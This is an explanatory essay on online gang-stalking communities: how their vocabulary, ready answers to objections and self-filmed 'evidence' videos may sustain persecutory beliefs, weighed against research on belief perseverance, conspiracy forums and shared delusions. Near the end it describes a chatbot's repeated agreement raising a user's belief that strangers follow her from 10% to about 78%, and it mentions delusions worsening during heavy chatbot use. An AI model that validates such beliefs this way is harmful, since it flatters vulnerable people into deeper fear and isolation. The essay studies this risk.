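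Participants in these experiments judged short explanations, often about strangers, and had no reason to be afraid. The effect could be stronger in someone desperate for an explanation, or weaker in someone who knows their own experience in detail. It is not limited to targeted individuals, since *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?* reports that mental health professionals also prefer circular explanations that use a familiar diagnostic label. A doctor who tells a patient that they feel persecuted because they have a persecutory delusion is giving this kind of explanation.

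Shared words also mark people as members. Someone who writes about "perps" and "V2K" shows that they have read other members' posts, and Lustig and colleagues argue that this helps establish them as one of the group. *The psychology of incels*, on men who define themselves by their lack of sexual relationships, similarly argues that the community's terms help members make sense of rejection and turn private shame into a shared identity. According to *Inside the world of non-suicidal self-injury e-communities*, slang strengthens group solidarity and can speed up acceptance, and people who self-harm may also use it to hide what they are discussing.

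Targeted individuals generally want outsiders to believe them, but the community's vocabulary probably makes that harder. A police officer might listen to a complaint that the same man has been outside someone's house three times this week, but stop listening at the word "perps". If someone really is being stalked, the community's terms could hide the details the police need.

A distinctive name also makes more material searchable. Researchers use the term "data void" for a search that turns up little reliable information. Nieman Lab (2019) lists invented terms among five kinds of data void, and describes manipulators who coin a term and build up material around it. Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024) says these manipulators were trying to draw searchers into a body of content rather than to a single site. Most targeted individuals presumably have no such plan and are trying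 to describe their experiences. The search results can still look similar, because people who don't believe in the campaign have little reason to use its vocabulary.

The phrase someone searches for can affect whether the results include unreliable sources. In one experiment in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023), participants used Google to check news stories, including a misleading one about an "engineered famine" in the United States. Of the searches that contained that phrase, 63% returned at least one unreliable source, while none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" did.

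In all five experiments, people who searched for information about false stories became more likely to believe them, by 5.7 percentage points in the first experiment and 10.7 in the last. In the last experiment, belief did not increase among people whose search results came only from very reliable news sites, though the researchers had not assigned results at random. The participants were ordinary news readers, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for frightened people searching for an explanation of their own lives.

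Someone who searches for "strangers keep coughing near me" will probably find different pages from someone who searches for "gangstalking". The second person may find some sceptical articles, but will also find the forum. Members there share further reading, and 140 of the posts that Lustig and colleagues collected contain web links.

### One cough in the community's words

An invented example shows how these devices work together. It adds the term "noise campaign", which, according to Fort Worth Weekly, targeted individuals use for jarring sounds they believe their harassers time deliberately.

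| Sentence | What the new wording adds |
| --- | --- |
| A man coughed as I walked past. | Nothing beyond what a bystander could have heard. |
| A man coughed at me as I walked past. | "At" gives the cough a target, and therefore a purpose. |
| A perp coughed at me as I walked past. | "Perp" makes the man guilty and connects him to other perps. |
| A perp coughed at me again as I walked past. | "Again" turns earlier coughs, perhaps from other people, into part of a series. |
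| The noise campaign started again as I walked past. | "The noise campaign" turns the series into an organised operation that the reader should already know about. |

The last sentence no longer mentions a cough. Anyone who reads the first sentence can suggest that the man had a cold, but someone who reads only the last doesn't know there was a man or a cough to explain. That reader can sympathise or describe a noise campaign of their own. The writer need not be exaggerating, because each sentence may be an honest report of how the moment felt.

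### Whether the words strengthen the belief

Lustig and colleagues show how members' language presents the belief, but they did not measure how strongly anyone held it. They analysed posts from about seven weeks and did not track whether individual members became more convinced as they picked up the vocabulary. The wording could be a result of conviction and have no effect on it, since a person who is already certain will write "the gangstalking" just as someone with loud neighbours writes "the noise".

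Grammar also doesn't reliably show what a writer believes. The paper says that "the gangstalking is conceptualized as a persecutory delusional system" by psychiatric professionals, with the same noun and "the" that the researchers analyse in members' posts. People have to name something even when they deny that it exists. The researchers give examples that take the campaign for granted, but don't report how many of the 380 uses do so and how many question it.

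The paper also starts from the assumption that persecutory belief systems are socially constructed, meaning that people create and sustain them through language and other social processes. Its conclusion that members "co-construct" the belief system partly restates that assumption. The paper's examples are consistent with the assumption, but they would look much the same if members had arrived with their beliefs fully formed and learned only what to call them.

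A better test would follow newcomers over several months, recording which terms they adopt and regularly asking how sure they are. Researchers could also show people the first and last sentences in the table and ask what probably happened. For now, the nearest evidence comes from the experiments on labels, which measured how satisfying an explanation seemed, not how firmly people believed it. These experiments make it more plausible that the vocabulary hardens a belief by making it explain more than by making the person surer of it. For example, someone who has learned the term "noise campaign" can use it to explain the next car horn.

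## How explanations and collected evidence absorb objections

Someone who can explain the next car horn as part of a noise campaign can also explain why a friend thought it was an ordinary horn. Targeted individuals hear the same few objections from relatives, police officers and doctors, and their communities have answers ready. These answers make the belief more resistant to contrary evidence, and each one leaves the believer worse off in some way.

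### Answers to four objections

A friend may point out that coughs and passing cars are ordinary, but the believer's answer is that the harassers choose ordinary acts so that nobody else will notice. One writer whom Sheridan and colleagues quote describes harassment that would not look too obvious to an untrained eye. A believer who accepts this has no way to recognise a harmless cough, and going out becomes frightening. Of the 50 web accounts in that study, 13 (26%) described a changed way of life, such as no longer going to church or the cinema. In 17 accounts (34%), the writers reinterpreted past events. One of them had once put years of bullying down to bad luck or personal failings, and may have found it a relief to blame the campaign instead.

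A sceptic may ask why nobody has found proof if thousands of people are involved. In 32 of the accounts (64%), the explanation is that the authorities are covering it up. Sixteen writers (32%) included the police in the conspiracy, and ten (20%) described evidence that had not led the authorities to act. A person who believes the police are involved loses police protection, even against an ordinary burglar or a real stalker.

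If a doctor says that the belief is a delusion, the believer can answer that the campaign is meant to make its targets look mentally ill, and can take the diagnosis only as a sign that the harassers are succeeding. The fear of being made to look mentally ill is common on the forum that Lustig, Brookes and Hunt studied in *Linguistic Analysis of Online Communication About a Novel Persecutory Belief System (Gangstalking)*. The word "crazy" occurs 110 times there, almost always in connection with this fear. Ten of the 50 web accounts made doctors part of the conspiracy, and some of those writers described stays on psychiatric wards, which could make anyone wary. Believers who reject doctors miss out on treatment, including help with fear and sleeplessness that a doctor could offer without settling whether the people in the street are harassers.

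The last answer to objections is that relatives who doubt the story have joined the campaign. Twelve writers (24%) said this of family or friends. This belief can end the relationship, and the loss may then look like further proof. One writer described relatives and friends cutting off contact without saying why. Exhausted relatives might well do this, but it also fits the belief that the harassers had recruited them.

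These percentages count what people chose to mention, so they don't show how many would give each answer if asked. Smaller shares of respondents in the 2015 survey mentioned a cover-up or the involvement of police, doctors or relatives.

None of the answers is absurd, since real stalkers hide and police officers sometimes dismiss real victims, but the answers prove little. An event supports a belief only if it is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false. If police who were part of a campaign would dismiss 95% of complaints, and police would dismiss the same share if there were no campaign, a dismissal should leave the person exactly as confident as before. Claiming a cover-up can answer the objection that the police dismissed the complaint, but it doesn't make the dismissal evidence of a campaign.

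Each answer to an objection makes the account harder to refute but also less likely to be true, because it adds participants who must all be involved. If a person gave the police, doctors and relatives each an even chance of being involved, and the three were independent, the chance that all were involved would be one in eight. They may not be independent, because a campaign that could recruit police officers could perhaps recruit doctors too. Even so, the chance that all three are involved can't be higher than the chance that the least likely one is.

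Someone whose former partner is stalking them may face the same disbelief. But they can usually name the stalker, and evidence could show that they were wrong about a particular incident, for example if the stalker was abroad that week.

Some persecutory beliefs are easier to test than others. A post on Mind Hacks describes a patient who looked up a chewing-gum ingredient online and came to believe she had discovered a secret terrorist network and that the authorities were watching her through phone taps and hidden cameras. The researchers who reported the case argued that delusions about technology may respond well to therapy because a phone, unlike a spirit, has limits. That seems reasonable as long as the patient trusts the person who checks the phone.

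### Real programmes and real physics

Talk of a cover-up is more convincing because governments have covered things up. Before 2004, web pages about mind control were already citing MKULTRA, a CIA project that ran from 1953 to 1964. Turner (1977), in *Statement of Admiral Stansfield Turner Director of Central Intelligence*, told the US Senate that his staff had found papers on 149 subprojects. Six involved testing drugs on people without their knowledge, and eight concerned hypnosis. Officials had destroyed the main files in 1973. At the same hearing, printed in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), Senator Edward Kennedy said that investigators could not find anyone who remembered the details.

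Turner's list even includes work on "harassment techniques for offensive use". He does not describe this work, but the earlier internal reports he cites mention harassment substances and spray devices, so it may have concerned chemicals rather than following people.

A targeted individual who says that an American agency secretly experimented on people and destroyed the records is right, but it doesn't follow that an agency is now doing something similar to them. The scale is very different. Turner's staff identified three people who took part in the secret drug testing at CIA safehouses in San Francisco and New York, whereas gang-stalking is supposed to involve thousands. Some of the records also survived. A budget office had sent its own financial files to a storage centre in 1970, so the officials who destroyed the main files missed them, and an employee found them years later while answering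 freedom of information requests.

Paying thousands of harassers would presumably leave many more such records, so MKULTRA is a poor precedent for a vast operation that leaves no trace. It does not prove that every secret programme eventually comes to light, because nobody can count the ones that never did. Turner also testified that the CIA had stopped testing drugs on unwitting people, but someone who already believes in a cover-up would expect the CIA to say that.

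The belief in "voice to skull" devices borrows from physics in a similar way. *Does V2K Induce Brain Tissue Damage?*, by the campaign group Targeted Justice, cites the work of Allan Frey, who studied people's reports of hearing radar in the early 1960s. The effect he studied is real, and *Can the Microwave Auditory Effect Be "Weaponized"?* (Foster, Garrett and Ziskin, 2021) explains how it works. A very short pulse of microwaves warms tissue in the head, by a few millionths of a degree or less when the sound is only just audible. The tissue expands suddenly and sends a pressure wave to the inner ear, which the person hears as a sound.

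Frey's subjects heard a "click, buzz, hiss, knock, or chirp", according to *Review of Audiovestibular Symptoms Following Exposure to Acoustic and Electromagnetic Energy* (Lubner, Kondamuri and colleagues, 2020). Someone who could string such clicks into words would still have to beam them at one person for years without anyone noticing the equipment. Foster and colleagues describe an engineer who stood in the main beam of a large radar, 45 metres from the antenna, and heard sounds he found distracting but not distressing. The antenna measured 37 by 15 metres, and its pulses would probably have disrupted nearby electronics.

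Foster and colleagues concluded that the microwave auditory effect is unlikely to be used to harass or harm people, though they could not rule it out. Smaller transmitters at higher frequencies would be easier to hide, but much of the work on them is secret, and nobody knows exactly what exposure causes harm. Foster (2023) adds in *Can the microwave auditory effect be "weaponized"?* that an expert group commissioned by the US State Department looked for evidence that microwave attacks caused the unexplained illnesses known as Havana syndrome and found none.

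The real facts in a persecutory account are the easiest parts to check. A reader who looks up MKULTRA and Frey's research on hearing microwaves will find that both are real, and may come to trust the rest. But no such source supports the claim that an agency has chosen this particular person. Relatives and doctors can make matters worse by dismissing everything. If a doctor says that nobody can hear microwaves, a patient who has read about Frey will know that the doctor is wrong.

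### Fifty videos offered as proof

Members who can't rely on the police to investigate often try to gather proof themselves. In the forum posts, "collect" and "gather" are the words most strongly associated with "evidence". *Social Semiotics of Gangstalking Evidence Videos on YouTube* (October 2021) is a study of 50 videos that self-identified targeted individuals had posted as proof. Lustig, Brookes and Hunt searched for titles and descriptions that combined "gangstalking" with words like "evidence" or "caught on tape". They excluded songs, slideshows and videos of people just telling their stories, then transcribed the rest and coded the speech and camera work.

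The footage mostly shows people shopping, walking and driving. The makers use narration and editing to point out what they think matters:

| Technique | Example from the videos | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narration | A neighbour's light shines on the driveway of another house, and the narrator calls this targeting. | An intention that the camera can't record |
| Zoom | The picture closes in on the face of a supposed harasser. | A suspect among the passers-by |
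| Changes of speed | Shoppers rush past in time lapse, then the film slows to normal speed for what looks like a caretaker pushing a bin. | A sign that this is the important moment |
| Captions | Text points out a car's missing hubcap and says that the same car comes back twice. | A link between separate moments |

Slow motion makes a brief movement look important, much as the change of speed does in the shopping centre. Another video shows an overturned shopping trolley in a park, with a cemetery in the background. The maker explains in captions that the trolley stands for a dead targeted individual.

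Documentary makers use the same techniques, and pointing at something one finds frightening isn't dishonest. But zooming in on a face doesn't show what the person is thinking. The researchers noticed that narrators often choose words such as "staring", which describe something visible but also hint at what the person is thinking. Footage of a woman looking towards a petrol pump doesn't show whether she is spying, daydreaming or wondering why someone is filming her.

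If a viewer asks what is suspicious about a car, the video's maker can mention its colour, its direction or the driver's expression. The viewer can then ask what is suspicious about the colour. Lustig and colleagues think these questions could continue forever, and they link this to the philosopher Jacques Derrida's idea that signs only point to other signs. They suggest that clinicians might discuss how ambiguous such signs are instead of whether a belief is true.

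That could make for a better conversation, but it gives up too much, because some questions about the car can be answered. A number plate can show whether it was the same car each time, and the driver may turn out to live on the street.

### How filming provokes hostility

Many video makers describe filming as a way of fighting back. They feel powerless against a campaign they believe the police support, but they think the harassers are afraid of exposure. They thank their viewers and wish them well, while accusing or swearing at people in the footage. Making a video can give someone who has few friends left both company and a sense of control.

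Filming also changes how people behave. A shopper who notices a stranger's camera may turn away, stare back or ask the person to stop. One video maker took people turning their faces away as a sign that the harassers knew they were on film. Another filmed shoppers in a supermarket, accused them of gang-stalking and demanded to see the manager, who kept asking why he was filming everyone and then asked him to stop. In cases like this, the camera records a tense encounter that the person filming helped to cause, which Lustig and colleagues call something of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

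In a car park, a video maker repeatedly asked someone, "Why are you gangstalking me?" The question assumes the harassment is happening, so an innocent person can only reject it or walk away. Either response could look evasive to a viewer who already believes the accusation.

The videos can't establish who started the hostility because they don't show how these strangers behave when nobody is filming them. Some of the strangers may have been rude before the filming began, and people are unlikely to post footage in which nothing seemed to happen. The study has no count of how many of the 50 encounters turned hostile, so its examples make the process plausible but don't show how common it is. The researchers also did not measure whether the videos convinced anyone.

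### Why an explanation can outlast its evidence

Suppose the driver of the car with the missing hubcap turns out to be a neighbour on the way to work. The person who made the video has lost some evidence but still has an explanation of how harassers use cars. Experiments with ordinary students suggest that having such an explanation may be enough to sustain a belief.

In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave Stanford undergraduates case studies of two firefighters, one successful and one unsuccessful. The successful firefighter preferred taking risks in half the students' versions and preferred caution in the others. In the first experiment, which had 70 participants, everyone who read the cases also wrote an explanation of the pattern. The researchers then told most of them that the cases contained invented information and that nobody knew the true relationship.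 The students' opinions still differed according to which version they had read, and this disclosure made no statistically reliable difference across three measures combined.

The second experiment tested whether writing the explanation mattered. The researchers analysed data from 60 students, ten in each of six groups. In one measure, students predicted how often good and poor firefighters would choose the risky option on five new questions. The table gives the predicted percentage for good firefighters minus that for poor ones.

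| What the students did | Read that risk-takers do better | Read that cautious people do better | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the cases and never learned that they were invented | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Explained the pattern, then learned that the cases were invented | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Learned that the cases were invented without explaining anything | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

If the students had gone back to what they believed before, the gap would have been close to zero. Among those who explained nothing, it was still 45% as large as the gap among students who never learned the truth. Among those who wrote an explanation, it was 84% as large. However, every group that wrote an explanation later learned the truth, so explaining may have made the students surer from the beginning instead of protecting the belief afterwards.

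Anderson and colleagues think explanations last because they no longer depend on the original evidence. A student who has worked out that firefighters must take risks to rescue people still finds that convincing after learning that the two firefighters were fictional. In the first experiment, students who gave a general reason of this kind held on to the belief more than those who only restated the cases. In the second experiment, the link was weak and could have been due to chance. In discussions afterwards, the students said they had understood and believed the correction, but they thought it had little to do with whether the relationship was real.

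Similar effects appear in people's beliefs about themselves. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, gave 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, false results on the unfamiliar task of telling real suicide notes from fake ones. Students who had learned that the results were fixed in advance still judged their ability partly by them.

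Koehler's 1991 review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. Koehler argues that they have to assume it is true for a while, and that during this time they look for evidence that fits and neglect the alternatives. Tešić and Hahn also describe the link between explanation and confidence as a consistent finding. People who caption a video or teach a newcomer about noise campaigns are doing much the same thing.

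Newer experiments give less clear results. Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, tested 112 online workers and then 166 psychology students. Some read only how four psychological studies had been done, while others also learned the results, with or without an explanation. The researchers found little evidence that the explanations made people more confident in the results. But before rating each study, all the participants had to explain how it could have turned out differently, and this may have removed the effect. Anderson and colleagues had proposed a similar exercise as a remedy.

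There is less reason to expect much from asking someone to explain how the campaign works. A well-known experiment suggested that people take more moderate political positions after trying to explain how a policy works, because they notice the gaps in their knowledge. Crawford and Ruscio failed to confirm this in three studies with 306, 405 and 343 participants (*Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*).

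None of the participants in these experiments were delusional. The beliefs about firefighters were only minutes old, and nobody's safety depended on them. A frightened person who has used a belief to explain years of events may be much harder to persuade, but a delusion could also persist for reasons unrelated to explanation. The experiments show that people without any disorder can keep a belief after losing the evidence for it. Correcting one mistaken detail in a targeted individual's account may therefore achieve little, even if they accept the correction.

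### The accounts that members reject

Forum members don't defend every report of gang-stalking. When members tell someone to get psychiatric help, they accept that mental illness can produce such a report. Lustig and colleagues argue that this protects most members from the same diagnosis, because it treats mental illness as limited to a few people whose accounts are too extreme. Other posts attribute mental illness to the harassers.

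If a psychiatrist objects by showing a member an impossible story from the forum, the member can agree that its writer is ill and remain just as certain about their own experiences. The researchers found only a vague scale from believable to bizarre, so members can place themselves at the believable end.

When others on the forum reject a person's story, that person is among those harmed, since they may have come there because nobody else believed them. People can also come to suspect the community itself. One writer in the 2020 study of web accounts thought that most websites for targeted individuals were false and full of disinformation.

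Members who reject a gang-stalking story show that they can doubt such reports. A clinician could ask what made that story unbelievable and whether any of the member's own experiences have the same problem.

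## Whether the communities harden beliefs or attract people already convinced

A member who has an answer to every objection may have learned those answers from the community, or may have joined with a belief that no objection could change. Researchers who write about gang-stalking often suggest that its forums act as echo chambers, but few have tried to check whether members' beliefs change there.

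### What each explanation predicts

If the communities harden beliefs, members should become more certain after they join, and the most active members should change most. If the communities mainly attract people who are already convinced, newcomers should be certain when they arrive and stay about as certain. Both could also happen, if someone with a fairly firm belief joins a forum that makes it firmer.

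Comparing long-standing members with newcomers can't settle whether a community hardens beliefs or attracts people already convinced, because people leave. Suppose 100 people join a forum, half of them 60% sure that strangers are following them and half 90% sure, so the average is 75%. If the less certain half leave, the average rises to 90% even though nobody has changed their mind.

Timing also makes it hard to tell whether a forum hardened a belief. Someone whose illness is getting worse may become more certain of their beliefs and start searching for people who share them in the same month, so the forum would seem to have caused a change that was already under way. The same problem affects reports of delusions that worsen during heavy chatbot use.

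A better study would recruit people who have begun to suspect a campaign against them but have not yet found a community. Every month, researchers would ask how sure they are, how many events they attribute to the campaign, and what they make of an innocent explanation for one of those events. The answers would measure all three senses of hardening. The researchers could then compare people who join a community with similar people who don't, and check whether the joiners' beliefs were already changing before they joined. Researchers could not ethically send frightened people to a gang-stalking forum at random, but they could randomly offer some of them a support group that leaves the explanation open, and see whether their beliefs develop differently from those of the others.

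No study seems to have measured how sure people were of their beliefs before and after joining these communities. Heringer, Campos and colleagues searched five databases up to late 2024 for their systematic review, *Gangstalking*, and found only nine peer-reviewed studies that met their criteria. Three analysed language, three sorted the contents of people's accounts, and three were case studies. None of these methods can show how a person's certainty changed after joining.

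### Web accounts compared with survey answers

Sheridan and colleagues came closest to making a comparison. They found their 50 web accounts by searching Google for terms such as "gang-stalking" and "targeted individual" and following the first 250 relevant links. They kept accounts of more than 250 words in which adults wrote explicitly about their own experience. They sorted the contents into 24 categories drawn from the accounts themselves, then applied the same categories to what the 128 people who reported group stalking in the 2015 survey had written.

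| What the writer described | Web accounts (50) | Survey answers (128) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A conspiracy by several agencies | 80% | 32% |
| An official cover-up | 64% | 18% |
| Persecution as part of a global phenomenon | 38% | 6% |
| Past events that now look like gang-stalking | 34% | 16% |
| Physical interference or intimidation | 66% | 36% |
| Vandalism or theft | 32% | 11% |
| Harassment of family and friends | 26% | 12% |
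| Physical attacks | 22% | 8% |
| People following or watching them | 94% | 85% |
| Deliberate noise | 44% | 44% |
| Mind control | 40% | 40% |
| Voices sent into the head | 26% | 22% |

The first eight differences in the table were statistically significant. The other 16 categories, including the last four here, showed no significant difference.

Four of the eight concern the wider meaning of events, and the two widest gaps are for a conspiracy by several agencies and an official cover-up. Complaints of noise and mind control were equally common in both groups. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if people had similar frightening experiences on their own and then learned from a community what they meant. Their beliefs would then have hardened in the sense of explaining more. Neither set of accounts measures how sure the writers were.

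The details fit less well. The other four differences concern interference and attacks, which a community's theories would not obviously produce. "Voice to skull" is the community's own idea, yet it was almost as common in the survey.

The web accounts also mentioned nearly every category more often. Adding up the paper's counts gives an average of 9.3 categories per web account and about 5.7 per survey answer, though the researchers found no significant difference when they sorted people into four broad bands. Web writers may have mentioned conspiracies more often partly because they told more of their story. In 24 comparisons, about one would also look significant by chance even if the groups were the same. After a strict correction for this, five of the eight differences remain significant, but the difference in reinterpretation of past events does not.

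The way the researchers found the accounts could explain much of the remaining difference. They searched for the community's own terms, so they were bound to find people who had adopted its account of events. People answering a questionnaire about stalking are prompted to list incidents, whereas someone who publishes a web page may be trying to warn the public and has more reason to explain who is responsible. None of the 50 writers described the stalking as over, and the search would have missed anyone who had stopped believing in it and no longer wrote about it.

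Thirteen of the web writers (26%) and six of the survey respondents (5%) mentioned finding support online from others who said they were gang-stalked. Researchers could run a fairer test by checking whether these people were more likely than others in the same sample to describe a global conspiracy. The result would be rough with only 19 people, but it would not depend on comparing web pages with questionnaires.

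People can also pick up shared themes without joining an online community. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes patients who had delusions about the internet although they were unfamiliar with it. It also cites a study of Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000, which found that delusions of influence and control became more common after radio and television arrived.

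### Pairs who share a delusion

In shared delusional disorder, or *folie à deux*, two people who are close to each other hold the same delusion. It is a much older example of one person apparently passing a delusion to another. *Folie a deux. On the subject of a case identified during confinement* (Alvarado Dafonte, Soldado Rodriguez and Coca Cruz, 2021) describes a 47-year-old woman who went to an emergency room with her husband. Both said that neighbours were watching and harming them, and that two of their children believed it too. Only the woman had hallucinations.

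In the traditional account of folie à deux, one person is ill and the other is healthy but suggestible, and the healthy person recovers once doctors separate them. If that were right, it would be strong evidence of influence, because the healthy person would gain the belief through contact and lose it after separation. Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, tested this account against 42 published cases from 1993 to 2005 and an earlier review of 61 cases.

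Much of what they found does suggest influence. In 22 of the 42 later cases the pair were a couple, so shared genes are an unlikely explanation. Social isolation was a factor in 27 cases, and the second person had lived with the first person's psychosis for about six years on average. The second person's delusions were nearly always as intense as the first person's.

But the second person was often ill too. Twelve of the 42 had another diagnosis, including six with schizophrenia. In the earlier review, 48 of 54 had one, mostly depression, dementia or intellectual disability. Arnone and colleagues think that living with a deluded person may sometimes only trigger an illness that would have appeared anyway.

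The effect of separation is unclear. Doctors used it as the only treatment for eight of the 42 second patients, and most received medication. Arnone and colleagues infer that separation is often not enough, and they had found in earlier work that symptoms don't always disappear afterwards. However, the review reports which treatments patients received, not whether they recovered, and a doctor who separates a couple and prescribes a drug in the same week can't tell which helped. The evidence also comes almost entirely from case reports, as *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* points out, and doctors tend to publish the striking cases.

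These pairs make it plausible that someone can adopt a persecutory belief from a person they live with and trust. Many targeted individuals, by contrast, were afraid for years before they found the community, and its members are usually strangers who write to them from a distance.

### Conspiracy forums before and after people join

Groups can also push their members further in a direction they already favour, which psychologists call group polarisation. In a typical experiment, people rate a statement privately, discuss it in a small group and then rate it again. Groups that leaned one way before the discussion usually lean further that way afterwards. This seems likely to happen on a gang-stalking forum, since most contributors already agree when they join. But the experiments usually involve one short discussion of a political or practical question among people with no delusions, so they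 can't show how far months of posting would move a frightened person.

Researchers have studied the process over longer periods on Reddit, where they can read what people wrote before and after joining a conspiracy forum. In *Pathways to conspiracy*, Klein, Clutton and Dunn (2019) identified 15,370 people who later posted in the site's main conspiracy forum. They matched each person with a user who never posted there but whose first Reddit comment was in the same forum as that person's, within a day of it.

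Before they joined, members wrote more than the matched users about crime, theft and the law, and less about friends. The largest gap, for words about crime, was a little under half a standard deviation. Members also outnumbered the matched users 2.4 to 1 in political forums, where their language did not stand out. Klein and colleagues concluded that people with a conspiratorial outlook choose places where they fit in. This is good evidence of selection, but the researchers analysed only comments from before people joined, so they could not detect any later influence. They accept that a forum may amplify an existing tendency.

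Members of a community may influence people even before they join. *What Makes People Join Conspiracy Communities?* (Phadke, Samory and Mitra, 2020) compared 30,000 future members of 56 conspiracy forums on Reddit with 30,000 similar users who never joined one. The best predictor of joining was how much of a person's conversation elsewhere on the site was with existing members. Adding measures of this contact to a model based on individual traits improved its fit by 75%. Members may have drawn these people in, or a common interest may have brought both groups to the same discussions.

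Adding a measure the researchers called group polarisation improved the fit by only 5%. It counted pronouns such as "we" and "they" in exchanges before people joined. Those pronouns may indicate a sense of belonging, but they are weak evidence about whether discussion made anyone's views more extreme.

*Pathways through Conspiracy* (Phadke, Samory and Mitra, 2022), the main study of what happens after people join, followed 36,314 people from their first comment in the main conspiracy forum and divided each person's later Reddit comments into ten equal batches. People who stayed heavily involved or became more so used more and more of the forums' insider language and moved towards forums that cover every kind of conspiracy. Others lost interest and never picked up as much of the language. Words expressing anger and anxiety became less common in all groups, which would be unexpected if the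 forums simply made people more and more upset.

The study has no comparison group of people who stayed away from the forum. It also left out anyone who wrote fewer than 20 comments there or was active for less than a year, so it missed most people who looked around and left. The use of insider language shows that people learned to talk like members, but they could do that without becoming more certain of their beliefs.

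The forum appeared on Reddit's homepage in 2019 after the death of the financier Jeffrey Epstein, and many people came across it without looking for it. According to *Effects of Algorithmic Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (2025), these newcomers left sooner than people who had found the forum by themselves after Epstein's arrest, and their language remained less similar to that of established members. This suggests that exposure alone did little to draw most of them into the community.

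Research on other extreme communities supports both possibilities. *The Peripatetic Hater* (2024) cites studies in which signs of extremism increased after people joined hateful forums. It also cites a study in which people who watched extreme videos on YouTube already held strong racial and gender resentment.

All of this evidence is by analogy, because conspiracy theories are mostly about society, whereas a persecutory belief is about oneself. The two also tend to occur in different circumstances. *Differentiating paranoia and conspiracy mentality using a network approach* reports that people with a more conspiratorial outlook have more social support, which is seldom true of targeted individuals.

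Paranoid people may be as open to their peers' opinions as anyone else. In *Factors affecting conspiracy theory endorsement in paranoia*, Greenburgh, Liefgreen and colleagues (2022) asked 1,000 American adults to rate conspiracy claims and say whether people like themselves would agree. Participants were more likely to endorse claims that they thought similar people believed. The researchers had expected this link to be weaker among more paranoid participants, but it was not. The link may also exist because participants assumed that others shared whatever they already believed.

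### How much of the hardening claim holds up

It is well established that people with a suspicious outlook seek out conspiracy forums, and they very probably seek out gang-stalking communities too. Zoschak and Reyes say that these communities are insular and make little effort to recruit, and that outsiders don't often stumble across them. There is little reason to think that the communities cause persecutory delusions in people who had no such fears before.

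The communities plausibly lead people to explain more things with the same belief. Members supply names, culprits and a worldwide story, and these are more common in the web accounts than in the survey answers, although sampling may explain part of the difference.

The communities may also make a belief more resistant to contrary evidence. A newcomer finds ready-made answers to objections and hears fewer doubts. *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* lists a lack of correction from other people among the proposed reasons why delusions persist. Former conspiracy believers interviewed for *‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’* said that their community gave them a sense of belonging and made it harder to leave. Their memories of beliefs they have since rejected may be selective, and people who never left might describe their experience differently.

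No one has tested whether members become more certain. Many may already be nearly certain when they arrive, which leaves little room for an increase. Any effect on conviction is probably largest in people who arrive with a suspicion and are still looking for an explanation, so a study of established members would not detect it.

### Distress, loss and violence

People who hold the belief often suffer badly, whatever the communities contribute. In Sheridan and colleagues' comparison, 42% of the web writers and 45% of the survey respondents described psychological damage, and some wrote of depression or despair. The web writers more often described isolation (34% against 8%) and financial losses (24% against 11%). Lonely people have more reason to look for company online, so the figures for isolation don't show that the communities caused it.

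Believing that friends share one's conspiracy beliefs may ease distress. Suthaharan and Corlett (2023), in *Assumed shared belief about conspiracy theories in social networks protects paranoid individuals*, asked people to list their friends and acquaintances and say whether each shared their conspiracy beliefs. Among those who assumed that most did, people with larger networks reported less anxiety, depression and paranoia. Among the rest, network size showed no such link. The researchers questioned people only once and did not check what the friends believed, so they can't say whether assumed agreement reduced the distress. If it did, a community could make people feel better while helping to sustain their beliefs.

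A very small number of people who held the belief have killed others. Sheridan and colleagues cite a 2018 study of four men who together killed 28 people and injured 12. Zoschak and Reyes list five attacks in the United States between 2013 and 2024, but in two of them it is uncertain whether the attacker considered himself a targeted individual. A third attacker had also written about political grievances against the police.

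Lists like these can't show how often believers become violent, because they include only attackers and leave out everyone who held the belief and hurt nobody. The total number of believers is unknown. Zoschak and Reyes mention an estimate of more than 10,000 targeted individuals, which they could not verify, while Sheridan and colleagues' prevalence figures would imply about a million American adults over their lifetimes. Five attackers would be one in 2,000 of the smaller number and one in 200,000 of the larger. The lists also depend on news coverage, so they will miss most lesser assaults. To find out whether the belief raises the risk of violence, researchers would need the rate among similar people who don't hold it.

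Violent feelings are more common than violent acts. Eight of the 50 web writers (16%) and nine of the 128 survey respondents (7%) expressed hatred or violent impulses, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheridan and colleagues think serious violence is rare but note that some of these statements would count as warning signs in a professional risk assessment. A clinician who hears a patient talk about getting weapons or striking first should therefore ask about it directly.

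The communities' role in the attacks is just as uncertain. Two of the five attackers reportedly had some contact with the same support group for targeted individuals. Nobody has counted the people who contacted that group and never harmed anyone, or those it may have calmed.

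## Which of these processes one agreeable chatbot can reproduce

People choose to join a gang-stalking forum, so its influence is hard to separate from the beliefs they already held. Chatbots are easier to study because researchers can randomly assign volunteers to an agreeable or a neutral one, ask how sure they are of their beliefs before and after, and read the full conversation. Researchers have run such experiments on the effects of agreement and explanation, and have also measured how much chatbots adopt their users' wording. The volunteers were mostly members of the public discussing politics, puzzles or well-known conspiracy theories, so the results apply only indirectly to someone who believes that strangers are following them.

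### What five agreeing replies are worth

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that strangers are following her, which is odds of 1 to 9. She describes her week to a chatbot, which replies that her suspicion makes sense. She treats the reply as evidence and doubles her odds to 2 to 9. After five such replies her odds are 32 to 9, a probability of about 78%, although she has learned nothing new about the strangers.

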